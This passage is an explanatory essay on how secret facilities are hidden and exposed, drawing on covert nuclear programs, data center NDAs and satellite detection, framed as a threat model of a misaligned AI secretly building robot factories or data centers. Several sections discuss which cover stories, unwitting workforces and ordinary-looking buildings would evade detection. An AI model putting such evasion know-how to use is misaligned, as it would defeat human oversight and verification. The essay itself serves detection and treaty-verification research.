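Several states have considered banning local governments from signing NDAs with data center developers. A Minnesota bill to do so failed in the Senate in 2025 on a 32-32 tie. Senator Grant Hauschild, who voted against it, lives in Hermantown, which had not yet revealed its own NDA. He later said he hadn't known the details of the project or how local governments were using NDAs. A Wisconsin legislator introduced a ban in January 2026, and lawmakers in Florida, New Jersey, Oklahoma, Kentucky and Ohio have proposed similar ones. The AI Now Institute's local policy guide *NDAs* lists bills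 in New York, Michigan, Indiana and Illinois, none of which had passed at the time of writing.

The restrictions that have taken effect are narrower. In the summer of 2026, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned NDAs for data center projects at the agencies he oversees. The trustees of Big Rapids Township in Michigan prohibited officials and employees from signing them on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding. In Pima County, NDAs now expire 90 days before a public body votes on a project, and the county must then disclose the details. In St. Louis County, a proposed ban on commissioners signing them didn't get a second supporter.

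Under a rule like Pima County's, Hermantown's residents could have learned that Google was the client well before the rezoning vote instead of more than four months after it. But officials can disclose only what they know, and as late as December 2025, Hermantown refused to say whether it knew who the client was.

Limits on NDAs might also make a hidden builder easier to notice. When 25 of 31 localities have signed them, an anonymous client looks normal, and investigators have little reason to investigate one project over another. If most honest developers identified themselves early, a developer that stayed anonymous would stand out.

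## How were secret nuclear plants hidden, and what exposed them?

The people who try to find out who is behind a data center are usually neighbors and local reporters. A secret nuclear plant has to stay hidden from intelligence services with satellites, spies and a strong reason to look, so it is probably the hardest test of industrial secrecy. But the states that build such plants have advantages a misaligned AI would lack. They control the police, the land and the borders, and they can imprison a worker who talks.

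A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that making either is harder than designing the bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, using either calutrons like those at Oak Ridge or centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast. An enrichment plant needs special metals, precise parts and a steady supply of electricity. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel. Reactors give off a lot of heat, so builders usually put them near water. Chemists then extract the plutonium in another plant. Both materials are radioactive, and inspectors can detect a few stray particles by wiping a surface with a cloth.

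Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that assembling a nuclear weapon leaves far fewer traces than making the material for it, because a small laboratory may be enough. Governments therefore concentrate on finding the plants that make the material.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to make them. Each country declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors verify the declaration. An undeclared facility is one its operator has not reported to the authority entitled to know about it. Until the 1990s, the IAEA had very little power to look for such facilities.

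### Iraq's calutrons

After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq switched to enrichment and began work on calutrons in 1982, starting from unclassified Manhattan Project data. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, describe how they and other United Nations inspectors uncovered the project after the 1991 Gulf War. They estimate that Iraq's whole nuclear program employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Much of the early research took place at Tuwaitha, which IAEA inspectors visited regularly to check two declared reactors.

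In 1986 Iraq hired a Yugoslav state company, FDSP, to build a full-scale calutron plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, for more than $100 million. According to *EMIS Procurement*, from Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, the Iraqis told FDSP that the site would make heavy military equipment with large machine tools, a cover story that explained why it needed so much electricity. FDSP's engineers drew the plans in an Iraqi company's offices. After they handed over a finished group of buildings, they could not go back inside, so they never saw the calutrons.

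FDSP's staff noticed that their Iraqi supervisor often had to consult somebody else before he could settle a technical question. They correctly concluded that another organization was behind the plant, but they guessed that it was a Western European company rather than Iraq's own nuclear program. FDSP often worked for Iraq's military industries and seems to have had a policy of not asking what its buildings were for. Its staff kept building until an international embargo stopped them in September 1990, when the plant was nearly complete.

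Foreign suppliers didn't expose the plant either. Six European companies sold Iraq more than 5,600 tonnes of iron for its magnets. A Finnish company delivered about 540 tonnes of copper conductor. The Iraqis worried that such a specialized product would give them away, but the company doesn't seem to have suspected anything.

Intelligence analysts had mostly ruled out calutrons. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, they thought nobody would choose a method that the United States had found slow and inefficient in the 1940s. Davis and Kay call this a major intelligence error that outside experts also made. In *Iraq's calutrons* (2001), the physicist Gsponer says he worked out Iraq's plan in 1979 but wrote his report only in 1995. If his account is right, he understood the secret twelve years before the inspectors did, but this did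 not expose the program.

The war exposed Tarmiya in stages. Military planners knew the site existed and thought it might make centrifuges or missiles. Early in the war, an American plane that had been diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. Hundreds of people then hurried to carry equipment out, which showed that the building was important. The air force later destroyed the site, but the Americans were still mistaken about what it was.

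The first inspectors arrived in May 1991 and saw that Tarmiya could not have been a centrifuge or missile plant. One building had 132 large transformers beside it, which could supply far more power than most factories could use. During their visit, an Iraqi electrical engineer fled the country and said he had worked on a huge calutron project. Observers then spotted large round objects, possibly parts of magnets, that the Iraqis kept burying, digging up and moving.

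On June 28, inspectors turned up unannounced at a military compound and were refused entry. Some climbed a water tower inside the fence and saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Others drove around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq then admitted to the enrichment program. That September, inspectors found its personnel and purchasing records across the street from hotels where their teams had stayed for months.

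Davis and Kay judged that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. If the nuclear program employed, on average, half its final workforce from 1982 on, it used about 120,000 person-years of work without anyone exposing the calutrons before the war. The rule of thumb applied earlier to the Manhattan Project then gives an upper limit of 2.5 exposures per 100,000 person-years, or at most a 22% chance of exposure for 5,000 people over two years. That is not far from the Manhattan Project's 14%, but Iraq was a dictatorship where talking to a foreigner could be fatal, so workers in a freer country might talk much more.

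### Two large holes near Natanz

Iran started building an enrichment plant near Natanz in about 2000, though Iran Watch dates the start to 2001. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Iran's Natanz Facility* (2003), the complex covered nearly 100,000 square meters, and its two largest buildings were underground.

The public first heard of Natanz on August 14, 2002, from an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. In *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (Jafarzadeh, 2002), the group's spokesman said that officials passed the site off as a project to combat the spread of the desert and ran it through a front company. They told the local governor's office so little that it caused a serious dispute, and they turned away a deputy governor of the province who came to visit. Tennessee's governor caused similar friction at Oak Ridge,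 and in neither case does a local official's annoyance seem to have revealed the plant's purpose.

The opposition group had the right place but thought the plant would make nuclear fuel. It probably wasn't the first to find the site. In *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006), the nuclear analyst Jeffrey Lewis cites a trade journal's report that American analysts had grown steadily more suspicious since about late 2001. They relied on satellite images and information about Iran's purchases, and gave the IAEA the coordinates in mid-2002. Lewis thinks somebody then leaked part of this to the opposition group.

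The group's announcement was still useful because it showed independent researchers where to look. Albright and Hinderstein bought commercial satellite images of the site, and *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (Albright and Hinderstein, December 2002) concluded that it was most likely a centrifuge plant. Iran acknowledged the site and let inspectors in during February 2003. The rules Iran had accepted required it to declare a plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so building one in secret was not clearly a violation.

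Smaller sites stayed secret longer. Iran Watch's *Kalaye Electric* reports that Iran tested centrifuges with uranium gas at a workshop in Tehran between 1999 and 2002. The opposition group did not publicly name the workshop until February 2003, after Iran had dismantled the test equipment. According to Baragona (2003), the group said the workshop was registered as a watch factory. The workshop had finished its tests by the time it was named, while Natanz was discovered before it could enrich uranium on a large scale.

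### Al Kibar and Fordow

Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, around 2001. American officials later said North Korea had helped. The builders put plain walls and a roof around the reactor so that from above it looked like any other large building. American analysts noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was for.

In the spring of 2007, photographs taken inside a building in Syria confirmed that it was a nuclear reactor. Israeli agents had reportedly copied them from a Syrian official's computer in Europe. Israel bombed the reactor that September and said nothing about it. Within weeks, newspapers reported that the target had been a reactor, and the United States published some of the photographs in April 2008. Syria said the target had been an ordinary military building.

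The IAEA learned about Al Kibar only after the bombing. Baker describes how the agency tested Syria's explanations, including why Syria had bought a large amount of barite, a dense mineral that can block radiation. Syria said the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid. Syria had also canceled the rest of the delivery after the building was destroyed. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

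Iran built its second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, in tunnels at a military base. Western governments believed that construction began in about 2006, while Iran said 2007. American officials later said they had watched the site for several years and had become confident of its purpose in early 2009. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on September 21, 2009, and the American, British and French leaders announced it four days later. Iran said it had wanted a backup in case somebody attacked Natanz.

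It isn't clear why Iran disclosed the Fordow plant. An American official told reporters that Iran knew the plant had been discovered, and Baker cites a similar report. But Common Dreams (2009) found that the US government admitted in its written briefing that it didn't know the reason. The article suggests instead that Iran had become less afraid of an American attack. If so, Fordow is a weaker example of detection forcing a confession, although Western intelligence had still found the plant.

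| Site | Work began | Foreign services understood its purpose | Public learned of it | Years hidden from services | Years hidden from public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's calutron program | 1982 | Mid-1991 | Mid-1991 | About 9 | About 9 |
| Natanz | About 2000 | 2001–2002 | August 2002 | 1–2 | About 2 |
| Al Kibar | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | Late 2007 to April 2008 | About 6 | 6–7 |
| Fordow | About 2006 | Early 2009 | September 2009 | About 3 | About 3 |

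The least reliable dates are those on which foreign intelligence agencies understood each site, because agencies protect their sources and look more competent if they say they knew early. The start dates are also uncertain by a year or more. Even so, Natanz was probably the only site understood within two years of its start, and building it required two enormous holes in open desert.

The people known to have helped expose these plants were close to the secret. The engineer who fled Iraq knew he was working on calutrons, and the Syrian official had pictures of a reactor. No public account credits a bricklayer or truck driver with working out what the building was for. Such people may have helped without being credited, but FDSP's staff suggest that builders can notice a lot without drawing a useful conclusion. A misaligned AI that told no human its plans would have no equivalent of the Iraqi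 engineer or the Syrian official.

### The factory in Shah Alam

The case closest to an unwitting factory workforce involved Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a small Malaysian firm. It supplied parts from its factory near Kuala Lumpur to the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who secretly sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

In 2001 B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who worked with Khan, offered SCOPE a seemingly ordinary order for parts that were meant for centrifuges in Libya. According to the report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), the factory had about 30 permanent staff, who thought they were making parts for the petroleum and gas industry in Dubai. SCOPE made 14 kinds of parts and shipped them to Dubai in four batches between December 2002 and August 2003.

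When journalists visited the factory in February 2004, the manager said "they were just normal parts" and that he had made many that were more difficult. According to the Taipei Times (2004), 15 contract workers did the job under a $3.4 million contract. SCOPE's spokeswoman said the customer never told the company what the parts were for and the company never asked. The company didn't check its clients' backgrounds, and she said it would have no reason to turn down a similar order.

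The staff had seen some odd behavior from Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer Tahir had sent to work at the factory as a consultant from April 2002. Tinner took back his drawings whenever a part was finished and erased the copies on the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff believed him. When he left in October 2003, he took his computer's hard disk and his own personnel file.

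Many honest companies also keep their drawings from contractors, so Tinner's answer worked without a war or a government to justify it, unlike the appeals to military secrecy at Oak Ridge. A robot company could give the same answer about its designs.

The claim that nobody at SCOPE knew what the parts were for deserves some skepticism. The staff and managers had a strong motive to say so, and the government investigating the firm was led by the father of its majority shareholder. American and European officials said that such sophisticated parts had few uses besides enrichment. But when the police showed photographs of the parts to Malaysian nuclear experts, the experts said they couldn't be sure what the parts were for without seeing more of the machine. If the experts couldn't tell, a machinist who had never seen a centrifuge probably couldn't either.

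The police concluded that only Tahir and Tinner knew the parts would go on to Libya. According to a book by the journalist Ron Suskind, which Lewis cites, American intelligence had already recruited Tinner as an informant. OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation* says the CIA had penetrated the factory and that satellites followed five containers of parts to Dubai. Somebody there relabeled the cargo "used machinery" and put it on a German-owned ship, the BBC China. On October 4, 2003, authorities stopped the ship at Taranto, Italy, and seized the containers. The parts were still in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo on them. The CIA and Britain's MI6 told the Malaysian police about it in November.

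If Suskind is right, the man in charge of keeping the workers ignorant also gave the secret away. In the model with knowers and observers, that exposure came entirely from the knowers. This case isn't enough evidence that observers rarely expose a project, because the factory's staff and contractors together worked at most about 60 person-years on the order. Even if 1 observer in 100 exposed such a project each year, it's more likely than not that none of them would have done so in that time.

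An informant at the center did not reveal everything in time either. Tahir told the police that other equipment for Libya on the same ship got through, and that another delivery he arranged two weeks after the seizure also arrived.

### Found but not understood

Foreign analysts can know about a building for years without agreeing on its purpose. In 2018 researchers and journalists publicly identified a large hall at Kangson, near Pyongyang, as a secret North Korean enrichment plant. American intelligence had reportedly been watching it for years. But in 2020 Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, argued that the hall looked more like a workshop for centrifuge parts. Analysts were comparing pictures of the same roof, fence and truck traffic, and no inspector could go inside.

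North Korea itself supplied better evidence in 2024, when it published photographs of its leader, Kim Jong Un, walking among centrifuges. By 2025 the IAEA was describing Kangson as an undeclared enrichment facility. The site had been publicly known for about six years before the photographs were published, and there had never been any doubt about who directed it.

Inspectors can also lose knowledge they once had, as happened in Iran. Until Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and Fordow in June 2025, inspectors had been measuring Iran's uranium, including about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. By that November, they had been unable to check it for five months, and the IAEA could not say how much was left or where it was. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on February 28, 2026. The locations of the two plants are known, but the uranium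 would fit in a few trucks, and inspectors can't tell where it is now from a count made before the first attack.

### How inspectors get their leads

The IAEA rarely finds secret plants by itself. Baker found that its ordinary procedures had not provided the main lead in any of the four countries where it had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. It began investigating Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers that the United Nations had imposed after the war.

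After Iraq, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country, normally with 24 hours' notice. More than 130 countries have accepted it. Baker found no known case of a country building a secret enrichment plant or reactor while under the agreement, but he calls it nearly untested, because almost none of the countries that accepted it are known to have sought a bomb. The IAEA also takes time to reach a conclusion about each country. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with the agreement had undeclared material or activities.

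Declarations help even when they are false, because a country has to give details that inspectors can check, as they did with Syria's barite. Nobody has to declare a robot factory to an international agency, and no inspector has the right to visit one and ask whether the robots have back doors. A secret enrichment plant is also incriminating as soon as somebody identifies it, but a robot factory would not be, because it is a legal business.

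### The plants missing from the table

The table omits any plant that nobody ever found, so its lags may be too short. Baker gives two reasons why few undiscovered programs are likely to exist. A country that succeeds in building a bomb usually wants others to know, since a secret weapon deters nobody and brings no prestige. A new government may also reveal what an old one did, as South Africa's did after the country had given up its weapons. These reasons apply less to programs that failed early and quietly. They also don't apply to a misaligned AI, because it would gain nothing by announcing itself before it was safe from attack, and no successor would reveal what it had done.

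Allison and Herzog try to estimate how AI might change the chance of hiding a nuclear program. They give countries' ability to hide a score P and other countries' ability to detect a score D, starting at 20 and 50. The gap, P − D, determines the chance of detection:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4 × (P − D)))

AI raises P by replacing some of the experts and specialized suppliers that a country would need. D rises in jumps, because governments tend to improve detection after a crisis. The two scholars assume that countries attempt a secret program once every 20 years on average. Over ten years, the chance of at least one undetected attempt is 16% if AI progress is slow and 33% if AI capabilities double every seven months. If countries also become more willing to try as hiding gets easier, the 33% rises to 76%. Large early investments in detection nearly eliminate the risk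 when AI progress is slow but do much less when it is fast.

Allison and Herzog present their formula as a way to compare policies, not as a forecast, and its results depend heavily on the starting values. With a gap of −30, it puts today's chance of detection above 99.9%, a figure the record can't support. They justify their settings partly by the IAEA's target of detecting 90% of significant diversions of material, but Baker explains that this target applies to declared facilities and that the IAEA has no comparably reliable way to find undeclared ones.

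Their assumed rate of attempts has a similar problem, because they check it against only the secret programs that have been uncovered. Four have been uncovered since 1991, but two of those began earlier. The other two, over 34 years, give a rate of about 0.06 a year, close to their assumption. But if half of all secret programs had gone undetected, the true rate would be twice as high, and so would the expected number of undetected attempts in every scenario.

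## What can satellites and open sources detect?

American analysts could see the building at Al Kibar in satellite pictures but couldn't tell that it held a reactor. Those pictures came from government satellites, while private companies now sell pictures sharp enough to show a parked car. Open-source intelligence combines such pictures with other public material, like permits, job adverts and social media posts, so a journalist or a student can look for hidden facilities without a government's help.

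### What a picture from orbit shows

Most commercial satellite images are photographs taken in daylight. How much they show depends mainly on their resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, and anyone can download the pictures for free. Each pixel covers ten meters, which is enough to show a newly cleared field or a very large new building.

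Paid images are much sharper. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst can identify most of the equipment around a data center at 50 centimeters per pixel. The small fans on top of some cooling units only become clear below about 30 centimeters.

A big building is easiest to study during construction. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and walls, and then install cooling and power equipment. Each of these stages looks different from above. Pictures taken before the roof goes on may also show the interior layout, which the roof then hides.

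Power equipment is often visible too. An American substation usually looks like a gray lot full of metal frames and boxes, with power lines leading to it. But cables may run underground, some countries put substations indoors, and a substation next to a building may serve other customers.

Cars parked at a site suggest that people are working there. If 5,000 employees worked two equal shifts and all drove alone, an image could show about 2,500 cars, so it would be hard to hide the rough size of such a workforce. The image wouldn't show whether the drivers knew who they were working for.

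The Federation of American Scientists tested the method on a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the company building it, announced in October 2024 that construction had begun, and a free satellite image from the day before the announcement confirms this. An image from that May shows two fenced construction yards at the site, but not what the builders were planning.

In April 2025, Khazna said the building's "steel structures" were complete. An image from eighteen days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the frame doesn't seem to have been nearly complete until August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

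The analyst could check all this because she already knew where the building was and what it was for. According to the report, satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. The images also can't show who owns a building or who gives the owner instructions.

Satellite images can also be hard to get. In 2026 a recent, sharp image could still cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, though older ones were easier to get. In rainy places, clouds can hide a site for weeks. Governments can also restrict who sees the images. In March 2025, for example, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been getting through a US government program.

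### Counting fans

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the most detailed public attempt to find and measure large AI data centers. Staff at Epoch, a research nonprofit, usually start with a tip from a news story, company announcement, social media post or someone else's database.

The New York Times reported that Amazon was building data centers in Mississippi. Epoch's researchers read that some were in Madison County. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found a group of large new buildings that matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. Sometimes they find a site by accident. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, they came across new ones belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

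They then check for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, usually boxes with fans on top
- backup generators, which tend to stand in a row beside the building
- a substation nearby

Next they estimate how much power the computers use. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so the size of the cooling system limits how much computing a building can hold. Epoch's researchers studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove from the type of unit, the number and width of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. The rest is arithmetic:

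computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total power = computer power × peak overhead

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from lights and power supplies. The peak overhead adds the electricity that the cooling and other equipment use. Epoch normally sets the peak overhead at 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and at 1.4 for others, so a Google data center whose computers use 100 megawatts would need about 120 megawatts in total.

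One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Based on these fans, Epoch's model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual rule, less than 1% from the model's figure.

Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its model's results ranged from 77% to 118% of reference values from other evidence. But the researchers had used the same evidence to adjust the model, so it may do worse on new sites.

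The estimate can also be badly wrong if somebody misidentifies the equipment. The researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model can't measure them.

To estimate how many chips a data center has from its power, the researchers need to know which chips it uses. They often infer this from the owner and the opening date. For example, a Google data center that opened in early 2026 probably contains Google's own chips from around that time. This wouldn't work if the owner was unknown or the owner on paper was a front.

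Outsiders may not be able to confirm who uses even a well-studied site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, lists the site's computer power as 237 megawatts and names Google as the owner of the chips. It lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this "speculative".

By late November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 96 data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computer power. On December 3, Epoch estimated that the database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. A year earlier the figure was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

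Data centers missing from Epoch's database aren't necessarily hidden. Epoch's researchers concentrate on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, and haven't covered everything yet. The 46% figure therefore isn't the chance that they would find a secret data center. Also, most of the owners in the database announced their sites or applied for permits under a traceable name, and a hidden builder might do neither.

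### Heat

A satellite that records heat could in principle show whether the equipment in a building is running. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest looking for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day because their chips and cooling run constantly.

Older thermal images are too coarse for this to work well on small sites. Images from the American Landsat satellites have pixels 100 meters wide, so a building of 2,000 square meters would fill only a fifth of one. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on March 30, 2026, can distinguish details 3.5 meters across, so the same building would cover about 160 of its pixels. The Federation of American Scientists expects the satellite to reveal useful detail at data centers.

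Even sharper satellite images may not reveal a data center on the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered one that used 150 to 200 megawatts. In most open coastal water, it would warm the surface by less than the sea's temperature varies naturally. Other researchers had used satellites to follow warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant was about thirty times as powerful and released the water at the surface.

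Building a data center on the seabed would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables such a site would need. Teague and colleagues therefore recommend watching the ships and the shipyards. They consider the seabed an unlikely hiding place, partly because large AI training runs need constant repairs. They worry more about data centers in ordinary-looking industrial buildings, where deliveries and staff coming and going would look normal.

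### How small a data center can satellites find?

Several researchers have studied hidden data centers because they want governments to agree on limits to AI development. Such an agreement would achieve little if a country could break it in a data center nobody knew about. These researchers usually measure computing capacity in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can detect data centers down to a size of about 10,000 H100s, which use around 10 megawatts. A building for that many chips needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor but a very large cooling system. A row of cooling towers beside such a small building would look odd, since in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

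| H100s | Power | Typical cooling | Where else one finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small outdoor units beside a 12-meter container | 43% of American commercial buildings have similar units |

The 10-megawatt limit depends heavily on one experiment. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that finds data centers in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the experiment shows what one researcher could do, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

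Electricity records are of limited help because the amount of power a customer uses doesn't show what the customer is doing with it. A utility would notice a customer that used 10 megawatts day and night, but an earlier study put the number of data centers worldwide above that size at 335 to 1,325. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also use a lot of power around the clock. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use up to 500 megawatts.

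These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but that nobody could rule it out. Their evidence comes partly from chip sales. Their data covers chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s, of which Epoch had traced 15.7 million to an owner. They expect that researchers could trace most of the rest, which would leave about a million with no known owner. That limit is very loose, since it allows for ten hidden sites of 100,000 chips each.

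Scher and Thiergart also doubt that satellites can reliably distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. They recommend tracking the chips instead, which is feasible because very few companies can make them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images and open sources as supplements, most useful when inspectors can visit a suspicious site. It proposes six main ways to check that a country is following the rules. Three rely on technology in or around the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

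AI research is even harder to detect than AI training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers used fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing to come up with about half of the new techniques behind two leading models. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

### A factory that looks like a factory

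Most of this research would be of limited help in finding a misaligned AI's robot factory. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI says that large data centers are discoverable mainly because their enormous chillers are hard to hide. A robot factory wouldn't need them. It would have a big roof, a parking lot and a line of trucks. The Federation of American Scientists advises analysts that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, so someone looking for data centers would correctly rule the factory out.

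Robot manufacturing would also be harder to trace through its suppliers than chip manufacturing. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, so a government could start with those companies if it wanted to track every chip. Robots need motors, gears, batteries, bearings and metal, which many more companies make and which also go into cars and washing machines. Some parts, such as the hands of humanoid robots, are more specialized, but a list of their buyers would consist mostly of legitimate robot companies.

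Karnofsky's AI headquarters would have servers as well as factories, and a large enough group of servers would need the cooling and power that Epoch looks for. This would help an investigator most if the servers were on the same site as the factories, because servers rented from a distant cloud company would leave no sign there.

Satellite images might still expose a false cover story. If a company said it was building a furniture warehouse, an analyst could notice that the substation was far too big or that hundreds of cars stayed all night. But a company that openly made robots would not need a cover story. Its parking lot might even empty over time while more and more trucks arrived, which would suggest that robots were replacing the workers. That would not look suspicious, because every robot company would like to automate its own factory.

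### Silos in the desert

Open-source researchers have found some very large secret military projects. In June 2021 the Washington Post reported that Decker Eveleth, who worked with the nuclear analyst Jeffrey Lewis, had found about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in the desert of northwestern China. Within weeks, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists described a second field near Hami, with room for about 110 more. Researchers soon identified a third in Inner Mongolia. China hadn't announced any of the fields, which together had room for about 300 silos, compared with the twenty or so it had operated before.

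Eveleth knew to look for inflatable domes because China had put them over silos at a missile training area, presumably to keep out the weather and hide the work from view. He searched commercial images of other deserts and found the same domes at Yumen, about three kilometers apart in a regular grid. Some Chinese commentators suggested the sites were a wind farm, but the domes, trenches and grid fitted missile silos much better.

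The American military implied that it had already known about the silos, so the discovery may have been new only to the public. It was still impressive work for a few people using pictures that anyone could buy. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar case, in which the Open Nuclear Network used commercial images to show new tunneling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

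Eveleth had several advantages that someone looking for a misaligned AI's factory would lack. Anyone who recognizes a missile silo knows its purpose, and the same is true of a secret enrichment plant. The silos were in empty desert, with few similar objects to confuse them with, and he had seen the domes before. He also didn't have to work out who controlled them. Nobody has a picture of a factory that an AI secretly runs, and there is no reason to think it would look different from other factories.

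### Soldiers who went for a run

People who work at a secret site can reveal it without telling anyone about it. In November 2017, Strava, an app that records runs and bicycle rides, published a world map of about a billion of its users' activities, with busy routes shown as bright lines on a dark background. In January 2018, Nathan Ruser, a 20-year-old Australian student, pointed out that the map showed American military bases in Syria and Afghanistan, because soldiers had recorded their jogs around the inside of the perimeter fences.

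Some of the bases were already publicly known, but the map also showed the paths people used within and between them. Strava had removed users' names, and no single soldier's runs revealed much. The outline of a base appeared only after the company combined everyone's runs on one map. That August, the Pentagon banned deployed troops from using devices and apps that track their location.

A workforce of thousands would leave many traces like this. Workers list their employer on LinkedIn, review it on job sites and post photos from work. The company's job adverts show which skills it wants and how fast it is growing. If a firm that claimed to store furniture advertised for 300 robotics technicians, someone might well become suspicious.

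Unwitting workers would leave especially many traces, since they'd see no reason not to. But they can reveal only what they know or carry with them. The soldiers' trackers exposed their base by recording where they ran. A factory worker's phone would reveal the location of a building that is already on the map, and her LinkedIn profile would repeat whatever company name she had been given. A base in an empty part of Syria also stands out more in tracker data than a factory on the edge of Dallas, where thousands of other people jog.

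### One site in 100,000

When investigators search a whole country for one hidden site, even a good test can produce far more false alarms than real finds. As an invented example, suppose a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings, one of which is the hidden site, and an image-reading program flags such sites 95% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of other buildings. The program would probably flag the hidden site, but it would also flag about 1,000 others. Each flagged building would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the right one.

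A thousand false alarms could be manageable. At one day per site, checking them all would take about four person-years, which a government could easily afford, and AI could do much of the work faster. Fresh images at $1,000 per site would cost $1 million. But someone would first have to believe that there was something to find, and the analyst would need a way to tell the real site from the others when she looked closely.

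A second source of evidence can greatly narrow the search. Suppose investigators also have a test based on electricity records that is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Only about 10 innocent buildings would fail both. With a third independent test, perhaps based on customs records, the expected number falls to 0.1, and a building that failed all three would have about a 90% chance of being the hidden site. But the hidden site would fail all three only about 86% of the time, so investigators would sometimes miss it.

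Real sources are rarely so independent. An aluminum smelter uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat, so it could easily fail both a thermal test and a power test. If half the innocent buildings that failed the first test also failed the second, 500 would remain instead of 10. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with power records because a building that looks normal may still use an unusual amount of electricity. That is a good reason to use both, but it doesn't make their errors fully independent.

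The 95% is also optimistic for a disguised site. If each test flagged only 30% of disguised sites, all three would flag the real one less than 3% of the time. Investigators could instead check every building flagged by at least one test. That would give them about a 66% chance of including the right one, but they would again have nearly 3,000 innocent buildings to check.

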